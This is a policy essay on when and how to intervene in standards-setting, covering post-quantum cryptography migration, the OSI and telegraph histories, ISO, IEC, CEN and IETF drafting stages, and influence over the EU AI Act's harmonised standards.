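Suppose the standard takes 3 years to write, migration takes 8, the data must stay secret for 10, and a machine that can break the old encryption is 15 years away. The first three add up to 21 years, which is 6 more than the 15 available. People will keep using the old encryption until year 11, and anything they encrypt after year 5 must still be secret in year 15, so six years of data will be exposed. Each further year of delay exposes another year of data. Data that needs only four years of secrecy would be safe, which is a good reason to move the most sensitive systems first.

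The secrecy term drops out if the harm is not retroactive. A quantum computer could also forge the digital signatures that show a software update is genuine. A forgery made in year 15 can fool only devices that still trust the old signatures at that point, so the relevant total is 3 + 8 = 11 and the committee has four years to spare. The term also drops out for a brake or a plug, because a future hazard cannot injure past users. Some signatures are exceptions. A property deed signed today may need to be accepted in court in thirty years, and some devices have a signature key built into hardware that nobody can update.

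The actual post-quantum migration has taken longer than the one in the example. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers for candidate methods in December 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024. In November 2024 it proposed discouraging the weaker versions of today's public-key methods after 2030 and disallowing all vulnerable ones after 2035. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations in March 2025 to identify what they need to replace by 2028, move their highest-priority systems by 2031 and finish by 2035. The EU's member states agreed a roadmap in June 2025 under which every country should begin by the end of 2026, protect high-risk uses by the end of 2030 and complete as much of the rest as feasible by 2035.

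Data sent before these dates can remain at risk for years afterward. If a medical record is sent with the old encryption in 2034 and must stay secret for ten years, it is safe only if nobody builds a quantum computer that can break that encryption before 2044. Officials can reduce the problem by changing the encryption of messages before they change signatures, as several large companies have done. Google's Chrome browser began using a draft of one of NIST's chosen methods before the standard was final, then switched to the final version a few months after it was published. The switch was easy because Google controls the browser and could update it remotely, an advantage that makers of payment terminals and industrial equipment don't have.

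The eight years that NIST spent on its standards delayed them but also gave researchers time to find flaws in the candidates. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, broke SIKE, one of the remaining candidates, in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE had been submitted five years earlier and had attracted interest because its keys were unusually small. If NIST had hurried, it might have standardised SIKE. Chrome's early approach allowed for this danger by combining the new method with an old one, so that an attacker would have to break both.

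The year the hazard will arrive is usually the least certain number in the rule, especially for AI. If the harm would be retroactive and irreversible, it makes sense to plan for the early end of the plausible range. The other terms are easier to estimate and often large. If a European standard takes the average six years to write and products take another two to adopt it, a committee still waiting for clear evidence of a hazard less than eight years away is already too late to have the standard adopted before the hazard arrives.

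### Markets can move too late or too soon

A committee cannot rely on firms to move to a safer design without a formal standard. The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) and *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986) that markets can keep an old technology too long or abandon it too soon.

Excess inertia occurs when users stay with an old standard although they would be better off switching together. Suppose two firms would each gain 4 if both switched to a new standard, but a firm that switched alone would lose 6. If each firm thinks there is an even chance that the other will follow, switching first means an average loss of 1, so both wait. A standards committee can solve this problem with little effort when the firms want the same thing, because they can find that out at a meeting, but it helps much less when they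 want different things.

Excess momentum is the opposite mistake, in which new users adopt a new standard and ignore the people they leave behind. If 100 new customers each gain 2 from a new design, while 300 owners of older devices each lose 1 because software and spare parts disappear, society loses 100 overall. The new customers who made the choice bear none of the owners' losses. An official who backs the new standard to overcome inertia may make this worse, and it is hard to tell from outside whether users are stuck with the old standard or have good reason to keep it.

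For safety, this only partly supports waiting. A market can settle smoothly on a design that injures bystanders, so the lack of a visible coordination problem is weak evidence that no safety rule is needed.

### A formal standard that lost

People often cite the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) network protocols as a warning against standardising too soon. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) recounts that ISO began work on OSI in 1978 and published its seven-layer reference model in 1984. France and other European countries favoured OSI, but the internet's own protocols, TCP/IP, won the market. OSI survives mainly as a way of describing how networks work.

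OSI was early in that few businesses had large networks when ISO began work on it, but it had no head start on its rival, TCP/IP. Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn published the design of TCP/IP in 1974, the US Department of Defense began to adopt it in 1980, and the research network ARPANET switched to it in 1983. By the time ISO had a reference model, engineers could already use working TCP/IP software.

Faveri and colleagues give the US government much of the credit for TCP/IP's success because it used and bought TCP/IP. But it also required its agencies to buy OSI-compatible equipment from 1990 and dropped that requirement only in 1995, so purchasing can't be the whole explanation. Faveri and colleagues also draw on the historian Andrew Russell, who argued that OSI's openness to every interested party gave opponents many ways to delay it. On his account, ISO's slowness to finish was a bigger problem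 than its early start.

The computer scientist Andrew Tanenbaum also blames timing in his textbook *Computer Networks*, using an idea from the internet engineer David Clark. Research on a new subject comes in a wave, and a wave of industrial investment follows. The best time to write a standard is in the gap between them, when researchers understand the subject but companies have not yet spent much on it. Tanenbaum thought OSI had missed the gap. AI may have no such gap. Faveri and colleagues observe that companies are deploying AI systems at scale while basic questions about definitions and measurement remain open.

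A standard can be widely adopted and still have been set too early. In 2007 the EU passed the INSPIRE Directive, which required member states to make their environmental maps and data compatible. Officials wrote its specifications for data that seldom changes. When live sensor networks became common, the Netherlands had to build expensive connections between its air-quality monitors and the older system. Spain spent 48 million euros converting its land records to the required format, then found that the converted records worked badly with modern cloud services. Still, under the directive, users could reach more than 95 per cent of the required datasets by 2023. Faveri and colleagues blame the later expense on overly rigid specifications, which is a criticism of how officials wrote the standard as much as of when they wrote it.

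### The case for waiting with AI

Leicht makes a similar complaint about AI law in *A Moving Target*, written in July 2025, just after the US Senate removed a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In his account, the drafters of the EU's AI Act first aimed at AI systems built for particular uses. When powerful general-purpose models appeared, the drafters added provisions for these models, including thresholds based on the computing power used in training. Developers then began to get better results by letting a model compute for longer when answering, which made training thresholds a poorer guide to what a model could do. Leicht concludes that nobody yet knows enough to write comprehensive AI regulation.

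He nevertheless opposed the moratorium, because a sudden advance might call for urgent action, and he supports measures such as whistleblower protection, reporting duties and outside evaluation, which make sense whatever technique developers use next. These measures also produce information and are relatively easy to drop, so they are among the better early investments in Pindyck's framework too.

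Leicht's history is a stronger argument against detailed technical limits than against early work in general. A requirement to keep a record of serious failures would still have applied after every change he describes. He also does not show that waiting would end the problem. He admits that evidence of AI's effects on jobs, growth or safety may arrive only after a rapid advance has made it too late to respond. In that case, the decision maker would not get the information that makes waiting valuable in time to use it.

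*A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (NIST, 2024) offered a more selective way to wait. It sorted possible AI standards into topics that were urgent and ready for standardisation, topics that needed more scientific work, and topics that still lacked foundations. Terminology and risk management were among the ready topics. Methods for explaining why a model produced a particular output still needed foundational work. Standardising such a method now could oblige companies to produce explanations that are consistent but wrong.

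NIST's groups describe only the state of the science, but the decision also depends on what harm could occur while scientists catch up. A topic can be far from ready for a standard and still involve irreversible harm. In that case, it would be premature to write a detailed standard or to let products go ahead as though the missing knowledge didn't matter. It may be better to fund the research immediately and restrict the riskiest uses until it produces results. IEC 61508 takes a roughly similar approach, recommending against AI in safety-critical systems by default.

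### The case for starting early

O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung argue for early work on standards in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. They are concerned with transformative AI, meaning AI advanced enough to change society profoundly. Lawmakers often take safety requirements from existing standards, so they may overlook a good safety method that nobody has turned into a standard. The expertise and reputation needed to write standards also take years to build. The three therefore want safety researchers to join standards bodies before knowing exactly what they will ask for, and to study whether AI safety needs its own standards body.

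This is an argument for investing early in capacity, and it leaves open when to fix the content of a standard. That makes it much easier to defend, because a researcher who spends two years learning how a committee works has gained something useful even if the first draft proves mistaken, and nobody has had to redesign a product. The slow progress of the AI Act's standards has since given some support to the worry about lead times.

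Building capacity early still has drawbacks. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that standards work takes a lot of researchers' valuable time. They also list industry influence, slow procedures and limited public accountability among the drawbacks of relying on private standards bodies. In a reply to their post, someone who wrote an earlier report on AI standards raises a harder problem. Standards mostly spread good practice from the leading companies to everyone else, and it is difficult to use them to change what the leaders do. If the gravest risks come from the most advanced models, early participation might produce good rules for other companies but do little about the ones building those models.

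Faveri and colleagues cite the International Telegraph Convention of 1865 as a successful example of setting standards early. Delegates from twenty countries agreed on common rules for equipment, messages and fees, and within ten years direct telegraph links joined Europe's main economic centres. Faveri and colleagues conclude that the delegates acted before incompatible systems had become too entrenched.

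The history of the telegraph makes the 1865 convention a doubtful example of early action. Countries had already built incompatible systems, with different equipment and codes. Clerks at the borders had to copy messages by hand and send them again, which caused delays and mistakes. The convention fixed these existing problems fairly easily because states ran most of the networks, so the delegates represented the people who could make the changes, and every country gained from faster trade. The case shows that a late interoperability standard can work well when a small number of willing parties control the equipment. It offers little guidance on safety, where those who must pay for a change may gain nothing from it.

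The case for early measurement work is stronger for nanomaterials. In 2011 the European Commission recommended defining a nanomaterial as a material in which at least half the particles measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in one or more dimensions. Several EU laws on chemicals and medical devices depended on identifying such materials, but there was no validated method for testing whether a material met the definition. Different techniques gave different results, so laboratories could disagree about whether the same powder was a nanomaterial.

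NanoDefine, a research project with 29 partners from 11 countries, set out to solve this in 2013. Its scientists assessed more than 40 measurement techniques, compared results between laboratories and wrote 23 detailed procedures. They also built a software tool that helps users choose a technique for a given material. The Commission revised its definition in 2022, and the project's methods could be adapted to the new version.

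Faveri and colleagues infer that standardising measurement earlier would have been far cheaper, and say that the effort needed grows exponentially once incompatible systems are in place. They give no cost figures to support such a strong claim. They also report that measurement techniques were still changing rapidly at the time and that scientists had a limited understanding of how well each one worked, so a committee that chose a method in 2005 might have chosen badly. The case does support starting to compare methods before a law depends on the results. If the Commission had funded that work five years before it published its definition, at worst it would have paid for research that only identified techniques that didn't work.

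The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the same difficulty an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks and the value of safeguards arrives slowly. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act on limited evidence, but waiting for more may leave people exposed to serious harm.

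The two dangers do not apply equally to every measure. A test method published as provisional, or a duty to report failures that expires after three years, is unlikely to become entrenched. A numerical limit that manufacturers build into hardware is much more likely to, so it needs stronger evidence. Anyone who wants to release something that nobody can recall, such as the weights of a model with a new dangerous capability, should have to provide the evidence before releasing it.

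## Finding the stage at which a draft can still be changed

Someone who decides to act early still has to get a requirement into the text. Most outsiders first see a draft when a standards body invites public comment, and by then the body's experts have decided what the document covers and what its main terms mean. The draft can still change after that, but changes get harder to secure at each stage.

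ISO and IEC used to work under partly separate rules. In May, ISO (2026) announced that a single set, the *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), would replace them on 5 October 2026.

### Who can speak and who can vote

The members of ISO and IEC are national bodies, each representing a country, so a researcher or campaigner cannot vote directly. On each committee, a national body can be a participating member (P-member), which has to vote, or an observer, which can comment and attend meetings. Every national body can vote at public enquiry and in the final vote, even if it took no part earlier. Some international organisations have liaison status, which carries no vote, but those with the closest link can propose standards and appoint experts.

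The experts in a working group write the draft. National bodies appoint most of them, but they take part in a personal capacity. For most people, the practical way to get into a working group is to join the national committee that follows the subject and ask it to appoint them. The chair of the international committee has no vote but judges whether its members have reached consensus. Consensus means that no important group still opposes the draft on a substantial issue. Objectors have a right to be heard, but they cannot veto the draft.

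CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) describes a similar system, except that votes are weighted. CEN approves a standard if at least 55 per cent of the votes are in favour and the countries casting them have at least 65 per cent of the total population of the countries voting. CENELEC requires a simple majority of votes and 71 per cent of the weighted votes. In both organisations, a standard that fails the first count can still pass on a second, limited to one class of members.

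The IETF has no national members. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list and argue about a draft, and the group's chairs decide whether there is rough consensus instead of holding a formal vote. *Making Decisions in the IETF* (2026), a proposal circulated at the IETF in July, gives three conditions for such a decision: the group has authority over the matter, the outcome has enough support, and the group has dealt with any objections. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which consists mainly of the directors of the IETF's technical areas, then decides whether to approve the draft.

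The IETF's basic rules are RFC 2026 (1996) and RFC 2418 (1998). More than 20 later documents have updated them, according to the IETF's *WG Action*. A working group is merging all these documents into two new ones, which the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)* still listed as drafts in July 2026.

| Stage | Who can comment | Who decides, and how | Time | Changes still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
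| **ISO and IEC** | | | | |
| Proposal | National bodies | Two-thirds of P-members voting; four or five must also offer experts | 12 weeks, or 8 | Anything, before the ballot opens |
| Working draft | Appointed experts | Consensus of the working group | No fixed period | Technical content; a wider scope needs two-thirds of P-members voting |
| Committee draft | P-members, observers, liaisons | Chair judges consensus; two-thirds of P-members voting if in doubt | 8 to 16 weeks | Technical content |
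| Enquiry | All national bodies | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks | Technical content, but another vote must follow |
| Final vote | All national bodies | Same as enquiry | 6 weeks | Obvious editorial errors only |
| Review | National bodies | Committee confirms, revises or withdraws | Within 5 years, then up to 12 | Any, through a new project |
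| **CEN and CENELEC** | | | | |
| Proposal and drafting | National members, appointed experts, observers | Weighted vote to start, with five members committed; then consensus | Target dates for each project | Technical content |
| Enquiry | The public, through national members | Weighted vote | 12 weeks, or 16 | Technical content, but another vote must follow |
| Final vote | National members | Weighted vote | 8 weeks | Editorial errors; in exceptional cases, a technical fix to a deficient text |
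| Review | National members | Committee confirms, revises or withdraws | Within 5 years | Any, through a new project |
| **IETF** | | | | |
| Working group draft | Anyone | Chairs judge rough consensus | No fixed period | Anything within the group's charter |
| IETF-wide last call | Anyone | IESG considers the comments | At least 2 weeks, or 4 for a draft from outside a working group | Technical content |
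| IESG ballot | Area directors | Enough support and no unresolved blocking objection | No fixed period | Changes that resolve objections |
| After publication | Anyone | A new document has to replace the old one | No scheduled review | None in the published text |

CEN and CENELEC have adopted a faster procedure for some of the EU's AI standards, so anyone working on those should check the dates separately.

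### From proposal to final vote

An ISO or IEC proposal contains a title, a scope and either a first draft or an outline, so the proposer supplies the text that everyone else will edit. Before a proposal is made, a committee can study an immature subject for up to 24 months as a preliminary item. Once members accept a project, it has 36 months to reach the final vote, or 48 with an extension, and the central office cancels it if it misses the deadline. Together these limits allow about six years before the final vote.

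ISO and IEC call the committee draft the "principal stage" for taking national comments into account. Under the new rules, however, the chair can skip this stage without a committee vote after consulting the people running the project, unless skipping it could compromise consensus or quality. Anyone who plans to wait for the committee draft should ask the project leader early on whether there will be one.

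At enquiry, a committee has to answer every comment but need not accept any. If the draft passes, it can go straight to publication unless the committee makes a technical change. Even one such change requires another vote, so a tired committee has a good reason to treat a comment as a matter of wording if it can. CEN and CENELEC work in much the same way.

An ISO or IEC member cannot vote yes on condition that the committee adds something. It has to vote no and give technical reasons, and a no vote without technical reasons does not count. At the final vote, comments of this kind are filed for the next review.

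Drafts can be changed somewhat later at the IETF than at ISO. A single area director can hold up a draft with a blocking objection, called a "Discuss", until its authors resolve the objection. An outsider who has found a serious security flaw can still get the draft changed by convincing one director, whereas at ISO they would have to convince a large minority of countries.

### Why scope and definitions limit what follows

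If a standard defines a household battery as one mounted on a wall, every later clause about household batteries leaves out portable ones, however strict its tests are. Someone who notices this at the enquiry stage can ask for a one-line change to the definition, but that would change which batteries every test in the document covers. The committee would have to reopen clauses it thought it had finished and bring in makers of portable batteries, who may never have sent an expert.

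The ISO and IEC rules make scope harder to change than content. A simple majority of the P-members voting can start the revision of a published standard, but widening its scope takes two-thirds. An amendment opens only part of a standard to changes and comments. At the IETF, a working group's charter limits what the group can take up, and the chairs can refuse to discuss a good idea because it belongs elsewhere.

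One small piece of evidence about what committees do in practice comes from the IETF group that is rewriting the IETF's own rules. Its charter asked for narrow updates. By the group's third round of final comments in mid-2026, the changes listed in its IETF slides were mostly to wording, including one about the use of the word "optional". But a document that merges existing rules was unlikely to attract many deep objections.

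Office Open XML, Microsoft's document format, met much more opposition. The industry body Ecma wrote the standard and submitted it to ISO and IEC by a fast-track route that began at the enquiry vote. In September 2007 only 53 per cent of the P-members voting approved it and 26 per cent of all votes were against, so it failed both tests. National bodies sent about 3,500 comments. Delegates met for five days in February 2008 and agreed on some substantial changes, including a strict version of the format alongside a transitional one for older documents. They voted on most of the other proposed changes by form, without discussing them, and the standard then passed.

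Comments at enquiry can clearly change more than wording when enough countries vote no. Still, the main decision survived, which was to standardise a format modelled on Microsoft's existing one even though ISO had already approved a rival. Two cases are too few to show that enquiry mostly changes wording, which would require a count of accepted comments across many standards. The claim about scope is better supported, because the voting rules make scope harder to change.

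### When another body has already settled the text

CEN and CENELEC have to check whether an international standard would meet the need before they write their own. Under agreements between CEN and ISO and between CENELEC and IEC, the international body can also write a new text while its European counterpart runs its approval process in parallel. European members can agree on "common modifications", but they are then editing a text that a worldwide committee negotiated. At the end of 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC, 11,432 of their 22,809 European standards were identical to ISO or IEC ones, so for about half of them the stage that mattered most was probably at ISO or IEC.

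National standards bodies have even less room to make changes. They normally have six months to adopt a European standard with its technical content unchanged, and they must withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. They also accept a "standstill", usually from the day CEN or CENELEC takes on the project. During that time, with a few exceptions, they cannot publish a new national standard on the subject without permission. When a campaigner asks a national body for a stricter test, the body may have given up that option years earlier.

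Finished texts can also enter ISO and IEC from outside. A single adoption process has replaced the fast-track route that Office Open XML took. ISO presents it as a way to fill gaps and avoid duplicating work, which is reasonable if the original authors consulted widely. If they did not, the people they left out first see the text when its scope and structure are already complete.

The origin of a standard also determines who reviews it. CEN and CENELEC do not start their own review of a standard they adopted from ISO or IEC, so a European who wants to change one generally has to go to the international committee.

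### Arriving one stage late

Suppose IEC is about to start a safety standard for household batteries, and a fire researcher is worried that one overheating cell could ignite its neighbours. She wants a mandatory test in which a laboratory heats one cell until it fails and checks that the fire does not spread. The committee has 24 P-members, and six other countries will vote at the later stages. (All the figures in this example are invented, apart from the voting rules and periods.)

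Before the proposal goes to a vote, she has to convince whoever is writing it to include fire in the scope and the test in the outline. That may take her a few meetings and a short paper.

If she arrives after the working group has started and the scope covers fire, she needs an appointment as an expert, enough laboratory data to persuade the group, and perhaps two years of meetings. If the scope covers only battery performance, she also needs 16 of the 24 P-members to agree to widen it. She should draft the test as a requirement with a pass mark, because manufacturers could ignore a recommendation. If laboratories first need to compare their results, the committee can put the project on hold, and that time does not count towards the 36 months.

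At the committee draft stage, someone who wants to add a test typically has eight weeks to get a national body to submit its exact text. By then, the working group has built the document around other tests, and manufacturers may have designed products to pass them. The comment can still succeed on its merits, but it has to overcome objections that nobody would have had reason to raise at the start.

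If the committee accepts her test at enquiry, it would have to hold another vote lasting at least six weeks, and a project near its deadline may not have time. If the committee refuses, she can try to defeat the draft. That takes no votes from more than a quarter of the countries voting, so if 30 vote, she needs eight, whereas earlier she needed only one proposer. She would also have to do most of her persuading before the ballot opens, because the rules forbid formal discussion of a draft at official meetings while members are voting on it. If she defeats the draft, the committee might cancel the project, and buyers would then lose every other protection in the standard.

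At the final vote, eight no votes would still defeat the draft, but comments could no longer add the test to it. She would do better to ask for an amendment. ISO and IEC allow a committee to start one once the original draft has reached enquiry, so she doesn't have to wait for publication or for a review five years later. But the amendment goes through the same stages. Even if the chair skips the committee draft, enquiry and the final vote take 18 weeks in total, and drafting and answering comments will add to that.

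If the amendment comes into use 18 months after the original standard, and manufacturers sell 200,000 batteries a year, 300,000 batteries will have gone into homes without the test. The amendment won't protect their owners unless somebody recalls them. This is the main harm of arriving at the final vote instead of at enquiry, and it matters much more than the researcher's extra work.

### Signs that the window has closed

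Some of these signs are conclusive, while others mean only that a change would now take unusual effort:

- The final vote has opened at ISO, IEC, CEN or CENELEC, or the IESG has approved an IETF draft.
- The draft has passed enquiry and the committee plans to make no technical changes, so it can publish without another vote.
- CEN or CENELEC has finished a second enquiry on the same draft. The rules do not allow a third.
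- The hazard lies outside the scope, and fewer than two-thirds of the P-members voting would widen it.
- A European or national draft copies an ISO or IEC text that has already reached its final vote.
- An ISO or IEC project is near its time limit and has used its extension.
- Manufacturers are already building products to the draft, and laboratories have bought the equipment to test them. The procedure may still allow a change, but many more people now have a reason to oppose it.

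CEN and CENELEC have one emergency procedure. If a national member discovers a safety or health problem that needs urgent action, it can propose an amendment immediately, and the whole process must finish within four months. The member needs evidence of a real problem, which for a new product may mean that people have already been hurt.

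## Gaining influence in the bodies that write AI standards

The EU's AI Act is the best available test of early influence over AI standards, because the European Commission asked for the standards before the Act was law. Companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan, must meet the Act's requirements on data quality, human oversight, cybersecurity and other matters. Harmonised standards are meant to set out these requirements in detail.

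In June 2021 CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, to draft them. In January 2023, four months before the Commission's request, two outside groups, a trade union confederation and a small-business organisation, persuaded the committee to create a task group on widening participation. It is harder to establish whether early participants could change what the standards require.

### An early request and late standards

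| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards |
| 13 June 2024 | The European Parliament and the Council adopt the AI Act |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
| August 2025 | They miss a second deadline |
| October 2025 | They adopt a faster procedure for the delayed standards |
| 27 July 2026 | Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postpones the high-risk duties, enters into force |
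| October 2026 | The Commission cites the first standard, EN 18286, in the Official Journal |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties are due to begin for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties are due to begin for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts |

The Commission's first deadline gave the committee about 23 months, although a European standard takes six years on average. EN 18286 took 41 months from request to citation, which was late by the Commission's timetable but faster than the four-year average it now hopes to reach. The early request let the committee start drafting sooner, but the committee spent its first year working towards a law that legislators were still negotiating, and in 2025 the Commission had to replace the request with an amended one.

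The faster procedure lets CEN and CENELEC publish a standard after a successful public enquiry, without a final vote. They also asked small groups of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Dropping the final vote takes away little influence over wording, but national bodies lose their last chance to reject the text. The small groups are a bigger problem for outsiders. A charity with one part-time expert can follow a working group and object to a clause, but it has much less chance of changing the clause if a few people have already settled it elsewhere.

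According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the recitals of the 2026 regulation give late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons for postponing the legal duties. Because slow drafting helped to delay those duties, a company that disliked them had something to gain from a slow committee, though that doesn't mean any company stalled on purpose.

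Legislators reduced this incentive by choosing fixed dates. The Commission had proposed to start the duties once standards and other support were available, or on a final date if they weren't available by then. With fixed dates, providers will have to comply without the presumption of conformity if the standards are delayed further. This gives companies a reason to help finish the standards, provided they believe legislators won't move the dates again.

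The postponement will also have lasting effects. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Suppose a company starts selling a recruitment tool to private employers in March 2027. Under the original start date of August 2026, the tool would have had to comply from its first sale. Now the company can keep selling the same model after December 2027 without ever complying. Systems meant for public authorities face a stricter rule.

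The Commission's request covers only high-risk systems. Parliament and the Council added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, after the Commission's original proposal (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). Providers of these models have had legal duties since August 2025, but the Commission has not yet requested standards to support these duties. There is still time to influence those standards before a request fixes their scope.

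### The first standard and the one the Commission rejected

EN 18286 covers quality management, the written procedures by which a company controls its own work. These might specify who approves a design change, how staff test a system and what they must do after a serious failure. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that a provider who follows EN 18286 is presumed to conform with Article 17 of the Act, the article on quality management. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Most high-risk duties were originally due to begin more than two months earlier.

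A management standard of this kind can require a company to measure how accurate a recruitment tool is and how much worse it performs for one group of applicants than for another, and to keep the results. It does not set the acceptable level for either. Standards on subjects such as accuracy and data quality will have to deal with more of the disputed questions, so the citation of EN 18286 is only modest evidence that the system can produce those standards.

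An international standard on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, had existed since December 2023, and adopting it would have saved JTC 21 a lot of drafting. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, the European Commission said it had examined the standard and judged it unsuitable for Article 17 because of "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system.

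ISO management standards treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. If a bank's software wrongly refuses loans to a few hundred disabled applicants, the effect on the bank's profits may be tiny, while some applicants lose the chance to buy a home. ISO/IEC 42001 asks organisations to assess effects on individuals and society, so a careful bank following it could still protect those applicants. But the standard gives organisations much more freedom than the Act does to decide which objectives matter.

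The Commission's refusal to accept ISO/IEC 42001 in support of Article 17 of the AI Act is the clearest documented case of it affecting the content of an AI standard. ISO/IEC 42001 was written for organisations worldwide, and the refusal made European experts write a standard around the Act's own aims instead. The experts still chose the clauses, and companies had to wait longer for a usable standard.

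### What the Commission can and cannot decide

The Commission has the most freedom before drafting begins. It writes the request that determines which legal requirements the standards have to cover. For AI, it also required CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on their progress and on how they were helping small businesses and civil society take part.

During drafting, Commission officials can attend meetings, explain the law and comment on drafts, but they cannot vote and do not write the text. In February 2026, seven were registered as observers in JTC 21, including five from the AI Office unit that supervises compliance with the Act. One reason the Commission sends them is that, when it relied on outside consultants to assess standards, it often discovered at the end that a text was not good enough to cite.

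In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft. According to the European Commission, they found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together. The first deadline was only about two months away. Observers may have raised some of these points in earlier meetings, but a full review of the outlines a year before, when the scope was still easy to change, would have been more useful.

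The officials used a checklist that the Commission had agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under it, requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices and should concern the product's design and properties rather than the company's competence or resources. Tests should be reproducible. These criteria are hard to meet for AI because laboratories often disagree about how to measure a property.

The criteria give the Commission more control over how precise a standard is than over how strict it is. Suppose a draft requires providers of recruitment software to keep the gap between error rates for men and women "acceptably small". The officials could reject that phrase as too vague. If the committee replaces it with a limit of 5 percentage points, the officials have a weaker case for rejecting the draft, even if they would prefer 2. The Act sets no numerical limit, and the Commission accepts that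 it cannot interfere in technical content that meets the law's requirements.

If women have the higher error rate, a gap of 5 percentage points means 5,000 extra mistakes for every 100,000 women who apply, while a gap of 2 points means 2,000. The experts in the working group would decide which gap to allow, subject to a vote of the national bodies. That decision is partly technical, but it also sets how much unfairness to accept.

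The Commission's strongest power over a bad standard is to refuse to cite it once it is finished, so that following it gives no presumption of conformity. But refusal also leaves companies without a standard, which becomes a bigger problem as the legal duties approach. The Commission may therefore be more willing to accept a mediocre text if the committee delivers it late, which is another reason to raise objections during drafting.

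After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can make a formal objection if it thinks the standard falls short of the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. This process can correct the standard, but only after companies have built their procedures around it. Withdrawing the citation also doesn't help people whom a faulty system has already rejected for a job.

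The Commission could write the rules itself by adopting common specifications, which give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. The AI Act allows this in certain cases, including when the standards bodies miss their deadline or when their standards do not adequately address fundamental rights. The deadlines missed in 2025 seem to have met the first condition. Yet in February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans for common specifications, although it might issue guidance to fill the gap. It would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that failed its assessment.

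### Two counts of the same committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, published a count of JTC 21's members in January 2025. It classed 55 per cent of 143 members as representatives of companies or consultancies, including employees of Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google. That March, the committee's own task group on participation began a survey of experts in the working groups. In the survey, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half.

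Both results could be accurate, because they cover different groups of people at slightly different times and may also classify consultants differently. Suppose a committee has 40 company employees, 15 self-employed consultants and 45 people from universities, charities and public bodies. Business has 55 per cent of the members if the consultants count as business, while non-business members make up 60 per cent if the consultants count as independent. Some consultants work mainly for large AI companies and others don't, so neither classification is right for all of them.

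The survey may also overstate the number of charities and academics if they were keener to reply than company employees. The committee keeps the results on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot check the response rate or the categories. Corporate Europe Observatory's count has the advantage that anyone can read and criticise it, but the group had reason to look for corporate dominance.

Neither count measures influence over the text. National bodies cast the votes, and each delegation settles its position at home, where the mix of interests may be quite different. Within a working group, influence depends heavily on who has time to write. A company can pay a specialist to spend two days a week on a draft, while an academic may read it the night before a meeting. A better test would be to follow a few disputed clauses from the first draft to the last and record who proposed each change.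 At present, only people with access to the internal documents could do that.

The Commission defends a large role for industry because companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. This argument is convincing when the committee is deciding how to test a system, but less so when it is deciding how much error is acceptable, because the companies making that choice would have to pay for a stricter limit.

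### What public funding buys

EU law names four kinds of interest that should be represented in European standard-setting, and the Commission funds an organisation for each. According to the European Commission, all four organisations follow the work of JTC 21. The grants in the table are annual averages and cover standards on all subjects, including AI.

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grant | Part in JTC 21 |
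|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small businesses | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental interests | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on participation and is active in several working groups |

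Together the grants come to about €4.2 million a year. If an experienced specialist costs €100,000 a year, ETUC's share would pay for fewer than four people to cover everything from protective clothing to AI. The Commission's own evaluation found that EU funding offsets most of these organisations' standards costs. That is weak evidence that the funding is sufficient, because an organisation that can't afford to send an expert has no cost to report. The evaluation also found that the length of the process, the cost of taking part and a shortage of skills still held these organisations back.

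The grants have nevertheless bought some early influence. SBS, which depends partly on public money, leads the working group that produced EN 18286, the first cited AI standard. The leader of a working group organises its meetings and guides it towards consensus, and so has some say over which problems get attention. But the leader is supposed to act neutrally and can't simply insert a clause.

SBS's success does not help every underrepresented group equally. A small software company may want simple, cheap procedures, while a job applicant may want thorough tests that the same company would find expensive. Calling both "stakeholders" hides that disagreement. SBS still considers small firms too weak in the system. The *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December by SBS and two other business groups, calls for stronger representation.

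ETUC's task group has done more to inform outsiders than to change the text directly. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which covers work in both the European and the international AI committees, had reached its eleventh edition by November of that year. CEN and CENELEC report that it had about 500 subscribers. Such a newsletter can give a charity without an expert on the committee enough warning to contact a national body before the public enquiry.

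### The complaint about secrecy

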